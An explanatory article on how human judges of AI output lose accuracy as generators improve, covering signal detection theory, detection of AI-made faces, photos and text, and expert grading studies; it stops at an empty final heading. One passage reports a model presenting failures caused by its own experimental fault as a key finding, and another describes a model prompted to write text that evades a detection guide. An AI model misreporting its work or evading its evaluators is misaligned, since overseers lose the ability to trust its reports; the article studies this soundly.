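# Keeping human judges of AI systems accurate as the systems improve

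## What does it mean for a human judge to be calibrated?

A human judge of an AI system is a person whose verdict on the system's output is used as a measurement. The verdict may be a vote for the better of two answers, a mark on a rating form, a list of errors in a report, or a guess about whether a photograph is real. Automatic tests can do some of this work, but people do it where nobody has managed to write down the right answer in a form that a computer can check. People learn to judge using the systems available at the time, and companies replace those systems within months, so a rater whose accuracy was measured in March may be judging quite different output by September.

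Some of these judges are members of the public. On Arena, a website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the ranking for 16–22 November 2026 with 1,527 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家. Other judges are paid, and developers use their ratings in building models. Anthropic engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", according to its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as excerpted by ConductAtlas. Experts grade professional work. Epoch AI, a research group, gave six recent models tasks from its own working week, and none met the standard for employees, according to Hong (2026) in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, asked 524 people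 to tell photographs of faces from the output of five image generators. Six AI companies have also agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) points out that providers watch ratings for signs that a release has gone wrong, buyers choose models from leaderboards, and developers train on human labels of what is acceptable. All three treat a change in the ratings as evidence of a change in the AI system. That is only safe if the raters' standards have stayed the same, or if somebody knows how much they have changed.

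### Two meanings of the word

In engineering, calibration is a procedure performed on an instrument. The International Vocabulary of Metrology, the glossary that measurement laboratories share, describes two steps, which CF Metrologie's *What is a calibration?* reproduces. The first is to compare the instrument's readings with standards of known value. The second is to use that comparison to convert later readings into results with a stated uncertainty. The instrument itself doesn't have to be accurate. A kitchen scale that always shows 20 grams too much is usable if its owner knows to subtract 20 grams. It is unusable if nobody has measured the error, or if the error varies by more than its owner can accept.

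Psychologists also use "calibration" to mean how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. In *Metacognitive monitoring and calibration in the vocal emotion recognition task* (Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald, 2026), 100 listeners named the emotion in 18 recorded sentences and said after each one how confident they were. The calibration score was 1 minus the gap between a listener's accuracy and confidence, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Somebody who is 90% sure on average and right 60% of the time is overconfident and scores 0.7.

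This second kind, confidence calibration, doesn't measure how good the judge's verdicts are. A judge who says "fifty-fifty" on every item and is right half the time has perfectly calibrated confidence, but the verdicts are worthless. A judge who is 99% sure of everything but consistently misses 16% of flaws is badly overconfident. That judge still works fine as an instrument, because whoever runs the evaluation can correct for the known miss rate.

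For most purposes, an evaluation first needs judges to be calibrated in the sense that an instrument is. Their confidence matters when someone has to decide which verdicts to check, and even then it isn't enough for confidence to match accuracy on average. Sinvani and Fogel-Grinvald distinguish calibration from *resolution*, which is how well people can tell their own right answers from their wrong ones, item by item. A judge who is 70% sure of every verdict and right 70% of the time has perfect calibration but no resolution, so the stated confidence can't be used to choose which verdicts to check.

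### Hits, false alarms and the line between them

Measuring a judge's error requires items with *ground truth*, meaning a right answer that somebody knows independently of the judges, such as whether a proof has a gap or whether a face belongs to a living person. Some verdicts have no ground truth, because a person who likes the first answer better cannot be mistaken about that preference. IT之家 notes that the public ranking reflects users' subjective preferences and does not test absolute ability.

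Given ground truth, two numbers describe a judge who sorts items into flawed and sound. The *hit rate* is the share of flawed items that the judge flags. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound items that the judge flags by mistake. One overall percentage will not do in their place: if one item in ten has a flaw, a judge who waves everything through is right 90% of the time and has a hit rate of zero. (In detection studies a "flawed" item is a fake one. Guo and colleagues, for the images that people judged one at a time, worked out accuracy on fakes and on real photographs separately for this reason.)

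Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the middle of the twentieth century for problems such as watching a radar screen, explains where the two rates come from. Suppose that each item leaves the judge with an impression of how wrong it looks, and that this impression is a position on a scale. Flawed items look worse on average. But some sound items look odd and some flawed ones look clean, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The judge draws a line somewhere on the scale and flags whatever falls above it. That line is the *criterion*. The distance between the two curves is the judge's *sensitivity*, written *d'* ("d-prime") and measured in units of the curves' spread:

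*d'* = (mean of flawed items − mean of sound items) / standard deviation

Nobody can look inside a judge's head to read off the means, but if the curves are normal and equally wide, the two observable rates are enough:

*d'* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so *z*(84%) is 1, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(16%) is −1. If a judge only becomes stricter, both rates rise but *d'* stays the same. The formula therefore separates a judge's strictness from their ability to tell cases apart.

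In forensic science, moving the line alone can make a judgment much weaker evidence. Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, fitted this kind of model to the results of a large experiment on fingerprint examiners, who decide whether two prints come from the same finger. The model had two lines because examiners could give three answers. They reported an identification above the upper line, an exclusion below the lower one, and an inconclusive comparison in between. The upper line sat 2.97 standard deviations above the average for prints from different fingers. There, an identification was about 500 times as likely when the prints shared a source as when they did not. If the line were lowered to 2.75, that figure would fall to about 250, and at 2 it would be below 40. Examiners have no objective rule for where to put the line,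 and Thompson thinks they probably put it in different places in different circumstances.

(The fit also shows the limits of the tidy formula. Impressions of matching prints were about one and a half times as spread out as impressions of non-matching ones, and with unequal curves a single *d'* no longer describes the judge completely.)

*d'* is a property of a judge paired with a particular generator (the AI system whose output is being judged), not of the judge alone. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) makes the same point about synthetic faces, where the ability to detect them is "not a fixed property of either generators or observers". When the generator changes, the judge has a new *d'*, even if nobody measures it.

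### The same judge, a better generator

Suppose a judge's impressions of sound items form a bell curve around 0 and those of flawed items form one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that half the items are flawed. The judge flags everything above 1, the midpoint, which is the best threshold if all errors are equally bad. This judge catches 84% of the flawed items, wrongly flags 16% of the sound ones, and is right 84% of the time.

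The judge then starts rating items from a new generator in the same way as before. The new generator makes flawed items as often as the old one did, but the flaws are harder to see, so the flawed curve now centres on 1.

| | Old generator, line at 1 | New generator, line at 1 | New generator, line at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 84% | 50% | 69% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 16% | 31% |
| Right overall | 84% | 67% | 69% |
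| Share of items flagged | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| Flawed items among those passed | 16% | 37% | 31% |
| *d'* | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Half the flaws now get through, and accuracy drops by 17 points. Telling the judge to be stricter recovers only about two of those points, even if the line moves to its best new place, 0.5, which is again halfway between the curves. The judge catches more flaws, but false alarms almost double and cancel most of the gain. A flag is also weaker evidence of a flaw. Before accuracy dropped, it was about five times as likely on a flawed item as on a sound one, and after the line moves it is only a little over twice as likely. The other 15 points are due to lost sensitivity, which no change of standard will restore.

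"Best" here means fewest errors in total, which counts every error equally. In Thompson's model of a court, by contrast, a false conviction counts as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. If a missed flaw does far more damage than a false alarm, the line should sit lower still, and where flaws are rare it should sit higher. Moving the line does not move the curves apart again.

A "better" generator here means one whose flaws are harder for this judge to see, not necessarily a newer one. Guo and colleagues found that untrained people spotted faces from GPT-5 more easily than faces from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020.

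Would anybody notice the drop? Without fresh ground truth, probably not, and the records might even look like good news. The judge flags a third of the items where it used to be half. A careful programme would correct for the judge's known errors, as the owner of the kitchen scale does:

true share of flaws = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

With the old generator, this correction gives the right answer, 50%. The new system makes just as many mistakes, but the judge sees fewer of them. If the programme combines the new share of flags with the judge's old error rates, the correction gives 25%, and the programme would wrongly report that mistakes had halved. An out-of-date calibration is worse than a rough one here because the correction looks rigorous.

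The judge's confidence barely reflects the drop in accuracy. Suppose the judge had learned exactly how confident to be with the old generator, so that average confidence and accuracy were both 84%. If the judge keeps the same habits with the new generator, average confidence falls only to 81%, while accuracy falls to 67%. Much of this gap comes from items that look clean. An item at 0 on the scale used to warrant 88% confidence that it was sound, but now warrants only 62%.

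When right answers are scarce, the usual fallback is to give the same items to several judges and check whether they agree. Agreement is evidence of accuracy only to the extent that the judges err independently. If two judges form separate impressions of each item, they agree on 73% of items with the old generator and 62% with the new one, so the drop would at least give a reason to investigate. But judges who learned from the same guidelines and examples tend to look for the same signs. In the extreme case, they form identical impressions and agree on every item both before and after the change, even as their accuracy falls from 84% to 67%. A majority vote among more such judges would be no more accurate. Disagreement doesn't show that judges are inaccurate either, since two independent judges who are each right 84% of the time still disagree on more than a quarter of the items.

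A judge's hit rate can fall because the line has moved or because the judge has become less able to see the difference, and the hit rate alone may not show which. Suppose the judge is still working with the old generator but grows lenient, and the line drifts from 1 to 2. The hit rate falls to 50%, as it did when the new generator arrived, but the false-alarm rate distinguishes the two cases. The lenient judge's false-alarm rate drops to 2% and *d'* is still 2, so moving the line back fully restores the judge's accuracy. With the new generator, the false-alarm rate stays at 16% and *d'* has halved. A judge in that position needs something that makes the flaws visible again, such as new signs to look for, more time per item or a better tool. If nothing does, a different judge has to do the work.

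## Can people still tell AI-made images and text from the real thing?

People's ability to tell AI output from human work is relatively easy to check, because whoever builds the test knows where each item came from. Researchers have run such tests since before ChatGPT existed, so their results should show how people's accuracy changes as generators improve. Most people would probably expect accuracy to fall with each release until it is no better than chance.

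In 2021 Elizabeth Clark and colleagues asked people whether stories, news articles and recipes were written by a person or a machine. People were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50% with its successor, GPT-3, which is no better than chance, according to *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*. Training raised accuracy on GPT-3 only to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026). Around 2020 the best fake faces came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network makes images and another tries to tell them from real ones. People often failed to tell these faces from photographs, and in some experiments they thought the fakes looked more real, an effect known as "AI hyperrealism", according to *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*.

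The trend doesn't continue in later experiments. Many newer generators use diffusion, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, 172 people called diffusion-made faces real less often than they called real faces real, so there was no hyperrealism.

### Newer faces were often easier to spot

The most direct test of the guess is the face experiment by Guo and colleagues, published in October 2026, because it tested five generators with the same procedure. Three were GANs (StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and GRAM-HD), one was the diffusion model Stable Diffusion 3.5 (SD3.5), and one was the OpenAI image generator available through GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned each of the 524 participants to one generator and one of two short training courses. Participants judged ten single images and ten pairs of one real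 and one fake face before the course, then did the same with new images afterwards.

The general course was a five-minute video and ten practice questions covering flaws from all five generators. The specific course was a video of one to three minutes and five questions, all about the generator that the participant would be tested on. This is how often people were right about single images:

| Generator | Year | General course: before → after | Specific course: before → after |
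|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 56.5% → 67.6% | 58.0% → 68.4% |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65.3% → 72.0% | 65.1% → 79.2% |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72.8% → 77.3% | 70.0% → 83.3% |
| SD3.5 | 2024 | 88.0% → 81.2% | 89.4% → 97.4% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 75.1% → 75.7% | 82.0% → 93.9% |

Before training, people were least accurate at spotting faces from the oldest generator. Accuracy rose with each later generator up to SD3.5, and was lower for GPT-5 than for SD3.5 but higher than for any of the GANs. The order was the same for the pairs. Differences of a few points mean little here, because the two groups who saw GPT-5 faces differed by 7 points before either was trained.

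The likely reason is that the generators make different kinds of mistakes. Five annotators had listed the visible flaws in 100 images from each. More than half of the GAN faces with earrings had a mismatched pair. StyleGAN3 also left small oval or diamond-shaped patterns in the skin, which are hard to see without zooming in. GPT-5's faces had neither flaw, but more than half looked too perfect. Untrained people notice a polished, idealised face straight away but don't usually inspect earrings.

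The choice of real photographs may also have made the newer models' fakes easier to spot. The photographs all came from Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a public collection of portraits, and the standard StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 face models were trained on it. Their fakes would share its framing and snapshot look, whereas SD3.5 and GPT-5 worked from written descriptions. So the experiment refutes the idea that newer models' images are always harder to detect, but it doesn't establish that they are generally easier.

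After the general course, people's accuracy on SD3.5 fell by 6.8 points. They were already catching more than 90% of its fakes, and the course mainly led them to reject more real photographs. People who took it also became less accurate on real photographs in the StyleGAN3 and GPT-5 groups. A long list of flaws gives judges many reasons to doubt a real photograph, and most of those flaws don't apply to the generator they are judging. The specific course did much better than the general one for SD3.5 and GPT-5, but its advantage for the three GANs was not statistically reliable.

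Broad training can improve people's accuracy without making them suspicious of everything. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a 30-minute course that raised analysts' accuracy by 9 points, mostly because they wrongly flagged fewer real images as AI-made.

Five months later, 342 of Guo and colleagues' participants retook the second test without revisiting the course. Across the twenty combinations of generator, course and format, changes in score ranged from a drop of 7.3 points to a gain of 6.4, and none of the drops was statistically significant. Results on newly sampled images looked similar. Participants evidently remembered what to look for, but the new images came from the same generators, so the follow-up could not show whether what they remembered would still work on a generator released during those five months.

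### How 85% and 54% can both be right

Two experiments from 2025 seem to contradict each other. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, by Sunwhi Kim and Sunyul Kim, reports that 1,664 people were right 85.2% of the time about portraits from July 2025. The 165 people tested in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) were right 54% of the time.

The two studies made their fakes in very different ways. Kim and Kim showed 70 FFHQ portraits to ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, had each system write a prompt to recreate each portrait, and used each prompt to make one fake. Their participants also saw four practice images with the answers before they began. Pavão took captions of ordinary web photographs of men and women, ran each caption through Midjourney v7 several times, and picked the most realistic results by hand. Pavão's reason for this selection is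 that people who post fakes online also choose their best ones. That is a good reason, but it means the score measures how people do on the hardest cases.

Submitting only the most convincing of several fakes can lower a judge's accuracy a lot, even if the generator doesn't change. The judge in the previous section's example catches 84% of fakes and wrongly flags 16% of real items. Suppose someone who would rate every image exactly as the judge does makes five fakes and submits the one that looks least fake. The judge will catch it only if all five looked fake enough to flag, which has a probability of 0.84 to the fifth power, or about 42%. Overall accuracy falls from 84% to 63%, a bigger drop than the new generator caused in that example. Real pickers and judges won't agree perfectly, so the real effect would be smaller.

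Age matters nearly as much. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, reanalyzed almost the same data and found that people in their twenties were right 88.5% of the time and people in their sixties 65.9%. The ability to tell real portraits from AI-generated ones fell with age, but the tendency to favor one answer over the other hardly changed. The 85% average reflects a young sample. If each decade from the twenties to the sixties had equal weight, the average would be about 79%.

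People on computers also scored 3.65 points higher than people on phones in the original analysis. Age mattered more on phones, where being 40 years older went with a drop of about 24 points, compared with about 9 on computers. Small screens may hide the fine texture that people reported using, although the researchers didn't test this and participants chose their own devices.

Pavão doesn't report participants' ages or devices, so we can't tell exactly how much of the 31-point gap those differences explain. But the images must account for a good part of it, because even people in their sixties scored 12 points higher on Kim and Kim's portraits than Pavão's participants did on the Midjourney images. Within Pavão's own set, the share of people who were right ranged from 26% for one image to 87% for another, so a different choice of twenty images could have produced a very different overall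 result.

The generator's name alone also doesn't predict how well people will detect its images. Participants in the portrait experiment spotted 80% of ChatGPT-4o's fakes on phones and 83% on computers. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* also used faces made with ChatGPT, but its participants recognised only 20% of the fakes. They were right about 62% of the real photographs, so their overall score was 41%, worse than guessing. Each of these figures, like the earlier 85% and 54%, applies to a particular set of images, group of people and way of showing the images, not to human accuracy in general.

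### When the picture is of a broken phone

Results for faces may also not hold for other pictures. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested the kind of photograph people submit with insurance claims or refund requests, such as a dented car, spoiled food or a receipt. They collected 200 real photographs, had six generators imitate each one, and kept the first valid image each time. The 136 participants had no forensic training and couldn't zoom in. They were right 64.8% of the time, excluding the 5% of answers that were "unsure".

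People caught 93% of the fakes made by Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, 83% of those made by Hunyuan-Image-3.0, 62% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, 53% for GPT-Image-1.5, 51% for Flux-2-Max and 48.5% for Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image. All six generators were available at the same time, so release date can't explain differences this large. The results show that a good current generator can make very convincing fakes of ordinary objects, even when nobody picks out the best images. Pictures of objects such as receipts lack the idealised faces and overly smooth skin that give fake portraits away.

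Tan and colleagues describe the results for the two hardest generators as indistinguishable from chance. That is slightly too pessimistic, because people called only 35.8% of real photographs fake, a lower rate than for these generators' images. They could still detect a slight difference (*d'* is about 0.3, against 1.8 for Qwen-Image-Plus), though hardly enough for a court to rely on.

People were more suspicious of photographs of some subjects than others. They rejected 51% of the real photographs of receipts and missed 29% of the fakes. For damaged electronics, they rejected 31% of the real photographs and missed 43% of the fakes. An insurer that tested its staff on car damage would learn little about how they judge receipts.

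It isn't clear that looking longer helps. Pavão's participants did better on images they studied longer. But in the legal-evidence experiment, the fastest fifth of answers were right 72% of the time and the slowest fifth 61%, probably because people spent longest on the pictures they couldn't work out. In both cases people chose their own pace, so neither result shows what would happen if an employer gave judges more time.

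### Readers who spend their days with language models

The best result by human judges is for text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles and say whether a person or an AI system had written them. Four of the nine rarely or never used language models for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but flagged about 52% of the human ones, so they were close to guessing. The other five often used language models for jobs such as editing and copywriting. They caught 93% of the AI articles and flagged fewer than 5% of the human ones.

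The five then read four more batches, bringing the total to 300 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o1-pro, all models from 2024. For one batch, the researchers had GPT-4o's articles paraphrased to disguise them. For another, they paid the five readers to list the signs they looked for, turned the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past a reader who followed it. By majority vote, the five were wrong about 1 of the 300 articles.

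This result may not generalise, because the sample was only five people, and the researchers recruited four of them for having backgrounds similar to that of an early top performer. Frequent use of AI may have taught them what its writing looks like, or people with a good ear for prose may be more likely to take jobs like theirs. Knowing the subject of a text doesn't seem to be enough to identify AI writing. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) summarises a 2025 experiment in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic passages and 64% of human ones, and another in which 45 mental-health clinicians couldn't tell AI-written advice from experts' advice.

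*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) concludes that people cannot, based on 2,318 judgments of news items by 1,054 people, whose ratings of human and machine text did not differ significantly. But about 98% of the items were machine-written. If the judgments were divided in the same way, fewer than fifty concerned human writing, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. The six models, which included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were also old by the time the paper came out, and the newest was GPT-4o. The result is consistent with Russell and colleagues' findings for their four inexperienced readers, but it provides very little evidence about experienced readers or text from 2026.

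Nobody seems to have repeated Russell and colleagues' experiment with 2026 models. No repetition appears on arXiv or PubMed, where one would probably be listed. We therefore don't know whether experienced readers can still recognise AI-written text. Such text does still contain detectable traces. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), leading AI models detected it as well as specialised software did, on more than 36,000 documents, and could identify the passages that gave a text away. But these traces may be too faint for human readers to notice.

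### How a cue expires

These results make more sense if people rely on a collection of cues, each tied to particular generators and each failing at a different time, rather than on a general ability to detect AI.

The word "delve" is the best-documented case of a sign of AI writing that has become unreliable. Early versions of ChatGPT overused it, and it became a well-known sign. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) reports that its frequency in scientific abstracts began to fall after March and April 2024, around the time researchers named it as a sign. Writers had learned to take it out. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) reports that later OpenAI models also removed the word when they edited a text. A reader who still relies on "delve" will miss most AI text and will sometimes wrongly accuse a person who likes the word of using AI.

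Other cues last longer. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracked 17 words thought to mark AI-written text through the papers of a large conference on human–computer interaction. By 2024, eleven of them were more than twice as common as in 2021–22, but by 2026 only six were. The papers' wording had also become denser and their vocabulary wider, and those changes had not reversed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) looked at 14,484 words in scientific writing and found 796 that had surged since 2022, compared with 71 that had surged and then dropped back. The words that dropped back include some of the most famous, presumably because cues are removed once they become well known.

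A cue can also fail because human work changes. People have started to use words typical of ChatGPT more often in speech, according to *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*. If they write that way too, judges will flag more human text by mistake, even if the generator doesn't change.

One of Russell and colleagues' five experienced readers relied on cues that stopped working. Annotator 3 caught between 87% and 100% of the AI articles in the first three batches, but only 17% of those by o1-pro and none of the o1-pro articles written to evade detection. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-pro often used both. The reader's false alarm rate stayed at or near zero throughout, so there was no sign of a general shift in standards before the drop. Another reader, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, did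 well on GPT-4o but had more trouble with Claude, which overuses different words.

The group vote stayed accurate because the other readers looked for different cues. One checked the names, since about two thirds of the GPT-4o and Claude articles included an Emily or a Sarah. Another followed the flow of the argument, and another looked for quotations that didn't sound like speech. Names were also less useful for spotting o1-pro's articles, which tended to mention real people, but some cues still worked. The researchers never told the readers which articles they had got wrong, so Annotator 3 couldn't learn that informality was no longer a sign of a human author.

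## Can experts still tell when an AI system's work is wrong?

A reader can spot AI writing just by recognising the habits of the system that produced it. But to find a mistake in a tax memo or a treatment plan, an expert has to know or work out what the right version would look like, and the AI system may know more about the subject than the expert does.

Experts still find serious errors in new models' work. The number they miss is much harder to estimate, because most studies of expert grading have no ground truth beyond the experts' own verdicts. These studies instead report how often experts agree with one another, and inferring how often they are right from that requires some care.

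### What agreement between experts shows

In September 2025 OpenAI published *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built from real professional work in 44 occupations. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Graders from the relevant occupation received the original request, its reference files and two or more finished pieces of work without labels, then ranked the finished pieces. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models tested, and graders rated 47.6% of its work as good as the human professional's or better.

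The graders may sometimes have guessed which model wrote each piece. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. To see what that says about accuracy, suppose that one of two pieces really is better and that each expert has to pick one. When two experts disagree, exactly one of them is right. When they agree, they are both right or both wrong. So their average accuracy is:

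accuracy = 0.71 × (share of agreed verdicts that are right) + 0.29 × 0.5

Experts who agree on 71% of verdicts could have an average accuracy anywhere from 14.5%, if every agreed verdict is wrong, to 85.5%, if every agreed verdict is right. If they are equally good and make their mistakes independently, their accuracy is about 82%, but experts with similar training may well make the same mistakes.

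This figure is a simplification, because GDPval allowed ties and the graders also considered style, format and appearance. Some of the 29% must be differences of taste, where neither expert has made a mistake.

A much higher rate of agreement can also hide a lot of uncertainty about errors. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess peer reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Each paper had up to three human reviews, and the researchers added one each by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They split the reviews into 2,960 criticisms, and a scientist from the paper's subfield judged whether each one was correct. The scientist rated how significant the correct criticisms were and, for those with any significance, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

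| Reviewer | Criticisms rated correct | Rated correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but more of their correct points were important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human was statistically reliable. The comparison isn't quite even, because the AI models could make at most five criticisms per paper, which would have kept them from padding their reviews, while human reviewers had no limit. The scientists also picked the top-rated human after reading the reviews.

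For 27 of the papers, a second scientist rated the same criticisms, 908 in all. The two agreed on correctness 85.8% of the time. But scientists accepted most criticisms, so two people giving verdicts at random in the same proportions would have agreed about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. If both scientists rejected criticisms equally often, these figures imply that when one called a criticism wrong, the other agreed only about 36% of the time.

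Kim and colleagues prefer the statistic Gwet's AC1 to kappa, because kappa tends to be low whenever one verdict is much more common than the other. AC1 was 0.82, which they describe as almost perfect. That is a fair summary of all the verdicts together, but the scientists usually disagreed on the rejected items, which matter most to anyone who employs experts to catch errors.

AI graders now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time. Kim and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with scientists' verdicts on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than scientists agreed among themselves. At that level, agreement rates can't show whether the AI grader is better or worse than the experts. To find out, researchers need to know the right answers some other way, for example by planting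 flaws in sound work or using computer-checked proofs.

### What hand grading adds to a benchmark score

Experts' verdicts may still contain information that automatic scores lack. Epoch AI hand-graded models' attempts at its own work, and six models fell short of its standard for employees. Hong notes that these included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, even though those two lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

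The hand score is the share of checklist items that the work satisfies, and Epoch would hold a human employee to the same checklist. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that work scoring 65% still fails the task. They were writing about an earlier round, from October 2026, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with about 65% each. If an employee had submitted any of that work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. Some checklist items are also easier than others, so 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job.

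That round had 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research on data centres, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background a new employee would get, and made one attempt without human help. GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the index, but the two roughly tied when graded by hand.

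A 3-point lead that disappears in hand grading doesn't show much. With 11 equally weighted tasks, a model that fails one completely loses about 9 points from its average, so luck could easily have hidden a real difference. The gap between the two measures also doesn't prove that the human one is more accurate, because Epoch's standard includes a house style that one model may match better.

The individual errors are better evidence. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set too low a limit on how much text they could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' capabilities. This was a fault in the experiment, not a matter of taste. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have taken the result at face value, but people who run such experiments for a living noticed the problem.

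Epoch drops tasks that the models now do well. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are those where its staff can still find faults, so their continued success at finding them is weak evidence of how well they would check work that looks finished.

### Too little time, or too little knowledge

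An expert may miss an error because checking takes too long, because they don't know enough, or because training has shaped the system's work to please people like them. These causes can lead to the same wrong verdict, but they need different remedies.

Even the scientists who assessed the *Nature* reviews were short of time, although they worked far more carefully than most paid raters can. They spent 469 hours in total, or about 4.3 hours per assessment of a paper, and rated around 35 criticisms each time. That leaves about seven minutes per criticism, even if they spent none of the time reading the paper. The average manuscript ran to almost 9,000 words, and the median paper came with 18 code files.

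One of these scientists commented on a GPT-5.2 review of a paper about neural networks in quantum physics. The model had compared an equation in the text with the algorithm and the released code, and had found that readers couldn't tell which version the researchers had used. None of the other reviewers, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist was impressed and admitted to not reading code regularly, because "it would consume a substantial amount of time". The scientist didn't say whether they had checked the code in this case, but an expert with this habit would normally miss such a problem, despite knowing enough to recognise it once somebody points it out.

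Other errors are easy to prove. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not dealt with a known bias in climate models. The scientist replied that the paper did so explicitly, and gave the line numbers. Scientists made 37 comments about mistakes of this kind, in which an AI reviewer said something was missing from a paper that contained it. Finding the passage can take an expert a while in a long paper with supplements, but the passage then settles the question.

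The most common weakness in the AI reviews was ignorance of what a field considers normal, which scientists commented on 54 times. More time wouldn't have helped a judge from outside the field notice this weakness. In one case, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. A scientist who knew the field agreed that the detail was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep such material within the collaboration and nobody expects them to publish it.

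Sometimes experts lack information about the case that expertise cannot supply. The best data on this come from HealthBench, a 2025 test in which physicians read a conversation and an AI model's reply, then decide whether the reply meets a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. Most cases had two graders, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They said "met" 77% of the time, so if they had chosen at random in the same proportions, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

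Borgohain and Mariathas first asked how much of the variation in verdicts came from some physicians being stricter than others. The answer was 2.4%. Differences between criteria accounted for another 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the particular case. (That 81.8% isn't all disagreement. It includes differences between good and bad replies that both physicians recognised, and the overall rate of disagreement suggests that these make up about a quarter of it.)

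The small figure for strictness means that calibrating grades by correcting for each physician's usual strictness would do very little. Two physicians who are equally strict overall still disagree about which replies should pass. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual graders, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 points.

Missing information made a larger difference. A separate group of physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation left out relevant facts or was ambiguously worded. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where medicine had no settled answer, and in 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Presumably physicians can agree that a reply is right to say that nobody knows, but find it harder to agree about advice when they have to guess the patient's age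 or medication.

Even so, these labels explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The groups may also have differed in what the physicians had to judge. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, for criteria about whether the reply should have asked for more context, and such criteria tend to come up in conversations that lack it. Adding the missing facts is still easy to try, but it would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

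It isn't clear that sending each case to a specialist would do better. Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that working within one's specialty affected disagreement, but they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician received, so they could easily have missed an effect. Part of the problem may be that physicians don't always agree with themselves. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, but when pathologists reviewed the same breast biopsies twice, they repeated their first verdict only 53% of the time for one borderline diagnosis.

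Physicians also agreed most about replies that were clearly good or clearly bad. This is partly because the analysis used the same physicians' verdicts to measure a reply's quality. But it means disagreement could shrink just because a newer model gives fewer borderline replies. The physicians would then look more reliable even if they were no better at finding the errors that remain.

### When training rewards approval

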